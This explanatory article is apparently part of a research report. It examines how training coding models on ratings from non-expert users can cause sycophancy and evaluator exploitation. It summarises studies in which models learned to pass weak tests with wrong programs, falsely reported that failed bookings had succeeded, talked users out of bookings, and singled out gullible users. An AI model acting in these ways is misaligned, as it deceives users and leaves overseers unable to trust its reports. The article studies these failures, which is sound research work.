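Most of the premises are reasonable for the booking page. The shop owner does not want strangers to read her customers' phone numbers, and she would choose the sound version if she knew the difference. But the premise that she is more likely than not to choose correctly is false. When the defective page looks better, she picks the sound one only 30 percent of the time. Adding more raters like her then makes a wrong majority more likely, even if they all judge independently.

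A user who tends to pick the nicer-looking of two web pages may still do better than chance overall. Suppose the nicer-looking page is also the sound one in 80 percent of comparisons, and she picks it 70 percent of the time. She is then right in 62 percent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The majority of a large crowd with her habits would pick the nicer-looking page in nearly every comparison, and so would be wrong in nearly all of the 20 percent where the other page is the sound one. A developer who measured only the 62 percent average might wrongly expect a large crowd to be reliable, because the average does not show that users' mistakes fall on the same pages and so are not independent across the data as a whole.

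Correlation between raters also makes the average of their votes less precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The raters' votes contain only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The paper proposes that stressful working conditions could shift annotators' preferences, which nobody has yet shown, but the calculation applies to any influence that raters share. Correlation of this kind does not bias the average, whereas a systematic shift does so even when the raters are independent.

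For the same reason, agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. *JABER* (2026), which is mainly about AI judges, treats correct labels and a shared bias as two possible explanations for agreement.

### Hidden differences between raters

Raters differ in what they know and what they want, and the reward model usually has no information about who cast which vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such missing information "hidden context". For the booking page, the hidden context includes whether a rater tried to open the customer list from another computer.

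Standard preference learning provably combines different raters' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other outputs, and the learned reward ranks outputs by this count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. With only two outputs, the rule is a majority vote.

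Such a vote records which output a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an AI assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit from the mention and 20 percent gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the mention loses the vote by four to one. The access check could lose in the same way even among well-informed raters, if most of them found the login a nuisance and a few had customers whose safety depended on it.

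Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking matches the average benefit if the benefit to individual raters varies randomly around each output's average, independently and with the same distribution for every output. Simple guessing fits this condition. The shop owner's error doesn't, because she overrates the page with the open list and judges the sound page about right. More generally, the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

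Distributional preference learning, the proposed remedy, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data is influencing the votes. The method was tested on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on a mix of the two that did not record which quality each rater had judged.

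This kind of warning depends on disagreement among raters. A few experts who reject the booking page might widen its range of scores enough for a developer to look more closely. If no rater tries to open the customer list, the method has no disagreement about the list to detect.

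## Sycophancy: when the rating rewards agreement

A user who cannot read code can still tell whether an answer agrees with her, and many raters may favour answers that do. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition. For requests in which the user states or implies a false belief, they define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that its answer endorses the belief.

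Users who favour agreement will reward different answers depending on what they already believe. If one blames the database for a fault and another blames the browser, each will reward the explanation that matches their own. Collecting feedback from people on both sides doesn't cancel this bias, because the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

### Mistakes, obedience and sycophancy

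Suppose the repair-shop owner finds that two customers sometimes get the same appointment. This happens because the program doesn't check whether a slot is still free when it saves a booking. If she asks why and the model gives a wrong explanation, that is a mistake, not sycophancy, since she expressed no belief for it to agree with. Most code that looks plausible but is wrong is a mistake of this kind.

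Now suppose she writes that the calendar must be loading too slowly, so customers see old slots. The model is being sycophantic if it blames slow loading when it would otherwise have found the missing check. Researchers tell the two cases apart by giving a model the same problem with and without the user's opinion and seeing whether the answer changes.

Obedience also differs from sycophancy. If the owner asks for a faster calendar, the model can speed it up and still tell her that this won't stop the double bookings. Following her instruction becomes sycophancy only when the model also endorses her false belief or leaves out a warning because she would not welcome it.

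Accepting a wrong diagnosis is probably the clearest form of sycophancy in coding. Another form is praising a poor design, such as the owner's plan to send the whole customer list to every visitor's browser so that the page can greet people by name. A model may also report that a bug is fixed when it is not. That can be an honest error, but it is sycophancy if the model would have given the right answer to someone who wasn't hoping for a particular result. Silence is the hardest form to classify. When the owner says the page is ready and asks only for a new shade of blue, a model that changes the colour without mentioning the open customer list has accepted her implied belief that the page is safe to publish, but it may not have noticed the list.

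### Why users who cannot check the code reward agreement

The owner can see that her calendar now loads faster. If double bookings happen about once a week, she will probably rate the answer before another one occurs. If the model had corrected her, she would have had to give up an explanation she found convincing for one she cannot check. She would also have trouble telling a justified correction from a misunderstanding of her problem.

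In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how novices respond to the two kinds of answer. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each had 10 to 15 minutes to repair a faulty program that trains a classifier, with a chatbot's help, and then repaired a second program with a different chatbot. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the user's apparent misconceptions from another model that had seen the solutions. The researchers instructed only one of the chatbots to validate the user's beliefs.

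With the ordinary chatbot, participants achieved 49.3 percent of the possible improvement in the classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy. With the sycophantic one they achieved 4.8 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots similar shares of misconceived questions and relied on both about equally often, but they spent significantly more time following bad advice from the sycophantic one.

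Despite this difference, participants rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. Some blamed their own questions for the weaker answers. The ordinary chatbot correctly told another participant that the model was overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely). The participant rejected the correction and rated the chatbot's reliability low because of it.

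Training on that participant's rating would have taught a model to avoid a correct answer, but this is only one case. On average, participants did not reward sycophancy. They thought their programs had improved more with the ordinary chatbot and rated it higher for suggesting alternatives. Their ratings of helpfulness and reliability suggest that they mostly did not notice the sycophancy. The difference in performance may be larger than it would be in everyday use, because the experiment used a second model that knew the solutions and told the chatbot about participants' misconceptions.

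### When training increases sycophancy

Evidence that raters like agreement predates these coding studies. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and analysed existing preference data to look for a cause. Sharma's team found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. Shapira and colleagues note that this preference remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

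A preference of this kind does not always make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the exact condition. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the RLHF optimum, as before, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β)/Z, and Z equals the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model. Averaging A with the new probabilities and subtracting its old average gives

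change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Training raises sycophancy when it is positive, which means that answers that agree with the user also tend to have high values of exp(r/β). If the KL penalty is so strong that the model barely changes, sycophancy rises when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model accepts the owner's wrong diagnosis 20 percent of the time and that users prefer agreement by 60 to 40. With β at 0.2, training raises the rate to about 65 percent. If the starting model accepts the diagnosis only 1 percent of the time, the rate rises to about 7 percent. A model that already gives the right answer almost every time produces few agreeing answers for training to favour.

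When some agreeing answers fail visibly, the strength of training can also determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. Suppose that one in ten agreeing answers fails so visibly that it loses to a correction by 99 to 1, while the other nine still win by 60 to 40. The average reward for agreement is then slightly lower than for correction, so very light training reduces sycophancy. At β = 0.2, however, agreement rises from 20 to about 63 percent, because training shifts probability towards the agreeing answers that users liked and away from the one that failed.

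Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average.

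They then sampled several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but the questions did not involve code, and the reward favoured correction on most of them.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

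λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among its correcting ones. In the simpler example, where users prefer agreement by 60 to 40, λ is about 0.41, which cancels their preference. The paper proves that this correction gives the model closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The correction does not remove the starting model's sycophancy, so the owner would still get a false confirmation 20 percent of the time.

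Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers. Applying the penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. In the booking example, somebody would have to know that slow loading is the wrong diagnosis, which the owner's rating cannot show.

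The paper also suggests that feedback will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because any misconception in the request will affect the rating too. Users usually rate answers to their own requests, whereas a separate annotator may not share the shop owner's theory about her calendar. If this is right, moving from annotators to users could increase sycophancy even if both groups know equally little about code. Nobody appears to have tested this.

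### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

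The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

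This was OpenAI's early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment comparing the same update with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also said that memory can make sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

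Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over concerns like the testers', even when user tests looked good.

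The user test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the company had just added to training. People who enjoy agreement will reward it in both training and testing. A test of coding models would have the same weakness if it asked non-programmers which version they preferred.

The GPT-4o episode was not a coding case, and OpenAI's account does not report any effect on the quality of the model's code. The episode still makes a similar failure in coding plausible, because users' approval can dilute a strict training signal in any subject. Whether sycophancy would follow depends on how often users' false beliefs affect their ratings of code and how much weight the other signals keep.

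### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy can have sources other than ratings, and a recent study suggests that ratings may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

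Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, sycophancy scores were at least 92 percent as high as after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by automatic checks instead of preferences.

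This is strong evidence that RLHF is not the sole cause, but human preferences may still contribute. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the training data scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. Many of the fine-tuning examples also came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have originated there. Yang and colleagues could not check this because those models' training records are private.

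The mixed results also fit the covariance condition, under which preference training can reduce sycophancy if raters reward correction strongly enough. The study used preference datasets released with the models, whereas OpenAI had added reactions from people using a live product. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when many users rate answers to their own questions.

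### Measurements in coding assistants

Few studies have measured sycophancy in coding directly, and the most relevant ones partly measure something else. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tests two small open models on finding code smells, which are signs of poor design such as a function that is far too long. The main test used 700 pieces of code, about 18 percent of which had a smell. The researchers compared a neutral request with three that insisted the code was clean. In one of these the user claimed to be completely confident, and in another the code had supposedly passed an automatic check without warnings.

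The added claims changed between 38 and 73 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model, the code smell and the wording. The supposed check had the strongest effect. The general-purpose model found 50 percent of the overlong functions when the user merely sounded confident, but only 4 percent when told about the check.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. All three requests also told the model to answer "none", so a model could have been following that instruction. The user's claim was true of most of the code, too. In the most extreme case, one model flagged about 73 percent of the samples under the neutral request and none when the user said they were fine. Since fewer than a fifth had the smell, most of those reversals corrected a false alarm, but the model also missed every sample that did have the smell.

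Security research shows a similar pattern. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a study by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models judged whether functions were vulnerable after being given information about the author, the task or an earlier analysis. This information influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code rather than how well they told safe code from unsafe code. A user who reassures the model that the code is safe may therefore get fewer warnings, including correct ones. This resembles the general wariness of non-programmers who distrust AI code without checking it, except that here the user's confidence shifts the model's threshold for flagging code.

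*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 60 Java programs that were already clean. A simulated novice asked ten times in a row for further refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Across five models and 3,000 requests, the agents left the code alone only 454 times. Most of the measurable improvement came from the first round, but the agents kept editing. On the 50 smallest programs, they changed on average between 8 and 31 times the original amount of code before they first stopped.

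Much of this was obedience, because the user had asked for edits. It is more telling when an agent said the code needed no further work and edited it anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 24 percent of the turns containing such a statement on the small programs and in 72 percent on ten larger student projects. A keyword search identified the statements, so some of these cases may be misreadings. A simulated expert who gave concrete directions got even more rewriting than novices did before the agent first stopped.

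Repeated requests may themselves make a model more sycophantic. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models became more sycophantic when given more turns, feedback and chances to revise, and that false pressure from the user lowered their accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The study was not specifically about programming, but vibe coding consists largely of repeated feedback and revision. A shop owner who keeps saying that the calendar is too slow gives the model several chances to abandon a correct diagnosis.

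These studies show that what a user says can change a model's judgement of code or keep it editing needlessly. None compares a coding model before and after training on users' ratings, so they cannot show that the ratings caused the behaviour.

### When the user is right

Agreeing with users is often correct, because they know their own aims. If the shop owner says older customers will give up when they have to create an account, a model has little basis for disagreeing. Users are also sometimes right about facts. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an earlier test on mathematics and medicine in which models changed their answers under pressure in about 58 percent of cases, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

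This is a good argument against penalising all agreement. A coding model that learned to resist its users would be irritating and would lose information that only they have. The definition used by Shapira and colleagues avoids this problem in principle because it counts only agreement with false beliefs. In practice, a crude detector could also penalise a model for accepting a correction, which would make the model worse at the part of the job where the user knows best.

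The owner is the authority on what she wants, but not on how the program works. She can decide that customers should book without an account, but that decision doesn't make the customer list private. A good answer would let customers book without logging in, put the list behind a login that only she can use, and explain why the two pages differ. She might still rate that answer lower than one that simply called the page ready.

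## Evaluator exploitation: when the model learns the rater's weak points

Some raters already prefer tidy calendars, or like being agreed with, before training begins. A developer can measure these biases in the first batch of ratings and roughly predict how much training will amplify them. Other weaknesses barely show in those ratings because the starting model seldom writes anything that would expose them. For example, the repair-shop owner tests her page by making one ordinary booking. If most of the starting model's faulty pages crash on that booking, she catches them and appears to be a fairly good judge. Training can then make the crashing pages rare and faulty pages that pass her test common, so her ratings become unreliable even though she still tests pages the same way.

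Evaluator exploitation occurs when a model learns to gain approval by exploiting the weaknesses of a human or automated evaluator, without doing the task better. The model need not intend to deceive, because training repeatedly samples many programs and makes the approved ones more likely, which amounts to a search for anything the evaluator will accept.

### How training changes a false positive rate

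Suppose a request is difficult for the starting model. In this invented example, the model writes a sound page 10 percent of the time, a faulty page that passes the owner's test booking 30 percent of the time, and a faulty page that fails it 60 percent of the time. The owner approves every page that passes. An approved page earns a reward of 1 and a rejected page earns 0. With β at 0.2, the formula for the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of approval by e^5, or about 148.

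| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound pages | 10% | 25% |
| Faulty pages that pass her test | 30% | 74% |
| Faulty pages that fail her test | 60% | 1% |
| Pages she approves | 40% | 99% |
| Her false positive rate | 33% | 99% |

The user's false positive rate triples even though she tests exactly as before. The rate depends on the programs she sees as well as on her skill, so a developer who measures it on the starting model's output may badly underestimate it for the trained model.

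Sound pages also become more common, because even a weak test filters out broken ones. But faulty pages that pass her test still outnumber sound pages three to one, because she rates the two alike. Real training only approximates this optimum, and it could make the ratio worse if the faulty pages that pass are easier to learn than the sound ones.

### A training reward made of two easy tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human evaluators. Half of their study concerned questions about long texts, and the other half concerned programming, using a collection of difficult algorithmic puzzles called APPS. The puzzles have an average of 34 unit tests each, which are small automatic checks that a program gives the right output for a particular input. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its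 puzzle.

The team had too few human ratings of such programs to train a reward model, so it ran a pilot study to see how people judge them. The evaluators often relied on simple unit tests of their own. They wrote 2.4 per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The team therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest of its puzzle's tests, and 0 otherwise. The team counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

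This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts quite well. Its correlation with them in the main experiment was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

The team first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate correct solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with the two-test reward on about 2,200 puzzles. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged programs that the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 puzzles. All ten were experienced in Python, and the team had dropped recruits who cheated or worked carelessly.

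The students had up to ten minutes for each program. They could read the code and run it on their own inputs before stating how confident they were that it was correct. With full confidence, a right verdict paid $9 and a wrong one paid $1. The students did not know which model had written a program and never judged the same puzzle twice. The interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot.

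After the model was trained, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs' correctness barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, near the 50 percent expected from random guessing. On puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, their false positive rate rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The students gave most of the newly accepted wrong programs a confidence of 75 percent rather than 100, perhaps because they knew the puzzles were hard.

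Laziness does not explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten made more errors on those programs. If each student had been equally likely to do better or worse, nine or more would have done worse only about 1 percent of the time. The average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), which is about as much as one can expect with ten people.

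### How wrong programs passed the students' tests

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. Training had never used the students' tests, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict them. A simpler explanation is that people tend to try the same kinds of easy input, so a program that handles a puzzle's two simplest tests will often handle a student's tests too.

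In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.1 percent of a puzzle's full tests and the trained model's program passed 32.6 percent. Evaluators rejected the better program because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to spot. They struggled to follow the worse program's tangled structure, so they wrote three tests instead, saw the program pass all of them and accepted it.

Wrong programs generally became less readable. They had more branching paths and fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that each do one part of a job), so the students depended more on their own tests. But no person read any code during training, so tangled code could not have earned a reward by confusing anyone. The loss of readability was more likely a side effect of a reward that did not measure it, much as the owner's rating does not account for the access check on the customer list.

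The trained model also made fewer obvious mistakes. One puzzle asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and evaluators easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program included this check but was still wrong, and it passed five tests that evaluators wrote. Adding the check was a small improvement, but it also removed the clue that evaluators had been using to find bad programs quickly.

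Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write vulnerable code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### The same model rewarded on all the tests

To find out whether the weak reward was responsible, the team repeated the training with a reward for passing every test of a puzzle. Students judged the results on 160 of the 250 puzzles. This time correctness rose. Approval and the false positive rate increased much less than under the two-test reward, and the students' confidence better matched the programs' quality.

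In the booking example, if only sound pages earned a reward, the same strength of training would raise their share from 10 to 94 percent. The owner's false positive rate would stay at 33 percent, because faulty pages that pass her test would no longer have an advantage over faulty pages that fail it.

### Faults in the experiment

The question-answering half of the study has not held up well. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the study's code and reran part of it. The model had to answer questions about a long story, but the code cut the story off so early that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked enough information to answer. The reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, the trained model could rarely learn to be right and could raise its score mainly by sounding convincing.

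Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and told the model to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

Accuracy stayed close to chance when the stories were cut again and the other changes were kept, but the original pattern did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but the newer model or the new instructions must also have helped remove the pattern. The rerun covered one of the two question-answering setups and involved no human evaluators.

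The programming half has milder faults. The code limited both puzzle descriptions and the model's programs to 384 tokens. This cut off roughly 30 percent of the descriptions in one check and about 35 percent according to the critique's summary. A model that loses points when its program exceeds the limit may learn to write dense code, which could explain part of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the size of the effect without these faults is unknown.

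In the first version of the critique, published in December 2025, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result. That version also included a reply from the original team, which described its work as a model organism, a system built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. The team said that flawed rewards were part of the design, but that it had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

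The team had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a judge with no time to check a long article. It also defended the experiment as realistic, arguing that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this.

This defence works better for code than for reading. Even with only three minutes, the study's human evaluators could look things up in the story, but the reward model had no text to consult. For code, the two-test reward closely resembles a realistic evaluator, a hurried programmer who tries two or three easy inputs. The cut-off puzzle descriptions are harder to defend. The paper does not mention them, and it presents its training as standard practice, in contrast to earlier work in which researchers designed rewards to be exploitable.

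### What remains for code

The run with all the tests gives some reason to think that the cut-offs alone do not explain the programming result. Wen and colleagues report no change to the length limits for that run, so it presumably had the same cut-off descriptions and pressure to write short programs. The model still became more accurate and misled the students much less. The cut-offs may have a worse effect when the reward is weak, but only a full rerun could measure that.

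Wrong programs also seem to account for most of the extra approval. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35 percent, so about 65 percent of its programs were wrong. If students accept 18.3 percentage points more of those wrong programs, overall approval rises by about 12 points, compared with the 14.3 points that Wen's team observed. This estimate is rough because Wen's team measured the false positive rate on puzzles that both models got wrong.

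After a small model from 2024 was trained against a check about as weak as a hurried programmer's, hurried programmers accepted its wrong programs more often. This finding is fairly modest because the programs were attempts at self-contained puzzles rather than real users' requests. The experiment also didn't train a reward model on human ratings of code, the stage at which users' opinions would normally enter training.

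All the evaluators could program, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare people of different abilities. Even before the model is trained on her feedback, the shop owner probably accepts more wrong programs than the students did, which leaves less room for an increase. Tangled code can't mislead her, since she doesn't read it. But a program has to get very little right to pass her single test booking, so the model may need less training to exploit her.

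General caution may not protect a user who cannot judge code. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that non-developers may share professionals' doubts about AI-generated code simply because both groups have heard the same public discussion of its limits. Their survey also asked about general problems such as fragile code, not specific risks such as security holes.

### Failures that users cannot see

Wen's students worked much like paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead studied feedback from users, whom they simulated with language models. Carroll and two co-authors also wrote the critique of Wen's study. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and state that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that Wen's experiment shows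 how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In most scenarios, the same model also played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had pressed thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had pressed thumbs down. They trained the assistant on these labels, then repeated the process with new conversations.

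In one scenario, users wanted to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events. The assistant's booking tool always returned an error, which users could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether users should go at all, or asked for more details as if it had never called the tool.

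A coding agent could be in a similar position when the shop owner asks it to make her customer list private. If the command fails, she sees only the agent's message. A false claim of success would please her more than an admission of failure, and her thumbs-up would reward the agent for it. But real tools do not fail every time, so a coding agent could often report success honestly.

### Why a well-informed majority may not help

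In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking. Exploitable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their habits and to treat everyone else properly.

Knowledgeable raters may not outvote the rest. The formula for the RLHF optimum applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes anything the conversation reveals about the user. The formula has no term for how common that kind of user is. If the reward model can tell one kind of user from another, the ratings from each kind in effect shape only the responses given to that kind.

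In the earlier example, experts chose the sound booking page 90 percent of the time and non-experts chose it 30 percent of the time. Suppose 98 percent of the raters are now experts. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the groups, the sound page gets 88.8 percent of the votes, and the trained model almost never writes the defective one. If the prompts do reveal the group, the non-experts' votes determine what non-experts receive. With β at 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, the model writes the defective page for them about 99 percent of the time.

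In practice the size of the group still matters, because a model needs enough examples from a group to learn what that group rewards. The cues that identify the group must also be reliable. In their main experiment, Williams and colleagues gave the model background notes implying that the exploitable users were gullible. They later tried other cues, with equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users. The model learned to target exploitable users even faster when the only cue was that they liked red and the others liked blue.

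When users' opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. Users reveal much more about themselves, so replacing annotators with users may add a new risk even if the two groups judge code equally well.

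### Filters and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking scenario, the filter could stop the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though its input included the tool's error and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive.

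The team also mixed examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. In the therapy scenario, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the added examples, those tests often showed no change, and they showed none when 2 percent of users were exploitable. Tests that average over all users can easily miss behaviour aimed at a few of them.

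The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to a version with 27 billion parameters. All of these models are old and small by 2026 standards. The researchers also chose scenarios where they expected trouble, and none of the feedback came from real people. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but not how often it would happen with real users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is evidence from a real product that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can encourage flattery, though OpenAI's account does not describe the model targeting particular users.

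### Would a coding model give novices worse code?

Users' messages to a coding model often contain signs of how skilled they are. Someone who asks where to paste a command probably won't read the code that follows. If such users reward web pages that lack a login and experts reject those pages, a model trained on feedback from both groups could learn to omit the login only for novices. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers have compared the code that existing models write for different kinds of people, but those comparisons cannot show whether user feedback caused any differences.

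*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) comes closest. It analyses more than 35,000 solutions by two models, comparing neutral prompts with prompts that included a demographic persona. With a persona, the share of correct solutions fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points. The code was also less maintainable, and the effects were larger for junior personas than for senior ones, with declines of up to 9 points. However, junior developers are not the same as users who cannot judge code, and a small drop across personas might come partly from adding irrelevant text to the prompt.

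*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of explanation on a much larger scale. They ran 30.73 million Python programs from seven models, with personas that varied in gender, country and occupation. Country produced the largest raw differences in 12 of 14 comparisons. But after they allowed for unequal sample sizes and prompt wording, the typical difference between countries was no larger than noise would produce.

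Eren and colleagues found that occupation led to small, repeatable changes in the form of the code, but that no identity was at a stable disadvantage. This makes a general penalty for certain people less likely. It doesn't rule out the failure that matters for the shop owner, because the programs were answers to short benchmark problems, which have no customer list to expose. The team also raises the possibility that a model could pick up a user's identity from earlier conversation, which is how a chatbot would usually learn that someone is a novice.

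*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), an older study of factual questions, also had mixed results. It gave three models short biographies of the person asking, and in one experiment varied only the person's education within each of two countries. GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly. Compared with having no biography, Llama 3 answered science questions less accurately with every biography, but did better on a test of common misconceptions with most of them.

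Novices may also get worse code, even from a model that treats everyone identically, because they describe what they want less clearly. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Feldman and Anderson in which non-programmers' prompts had an average reliability score of 0.088. Even prompts that had worked once succeeded less than half the time when resubmitted. People with a little computer science training wrote better prompts and got better code.

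*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) had developers complete programming work with or without Google's Gemini and found that their security experience had no significant effect on how secure their code was. Among those with no security experience, developers who used Gemini scored slightly higher than those who worked without AI. All the participants were developers, however, so the study included no one like the shop owner, who cannot judge code.

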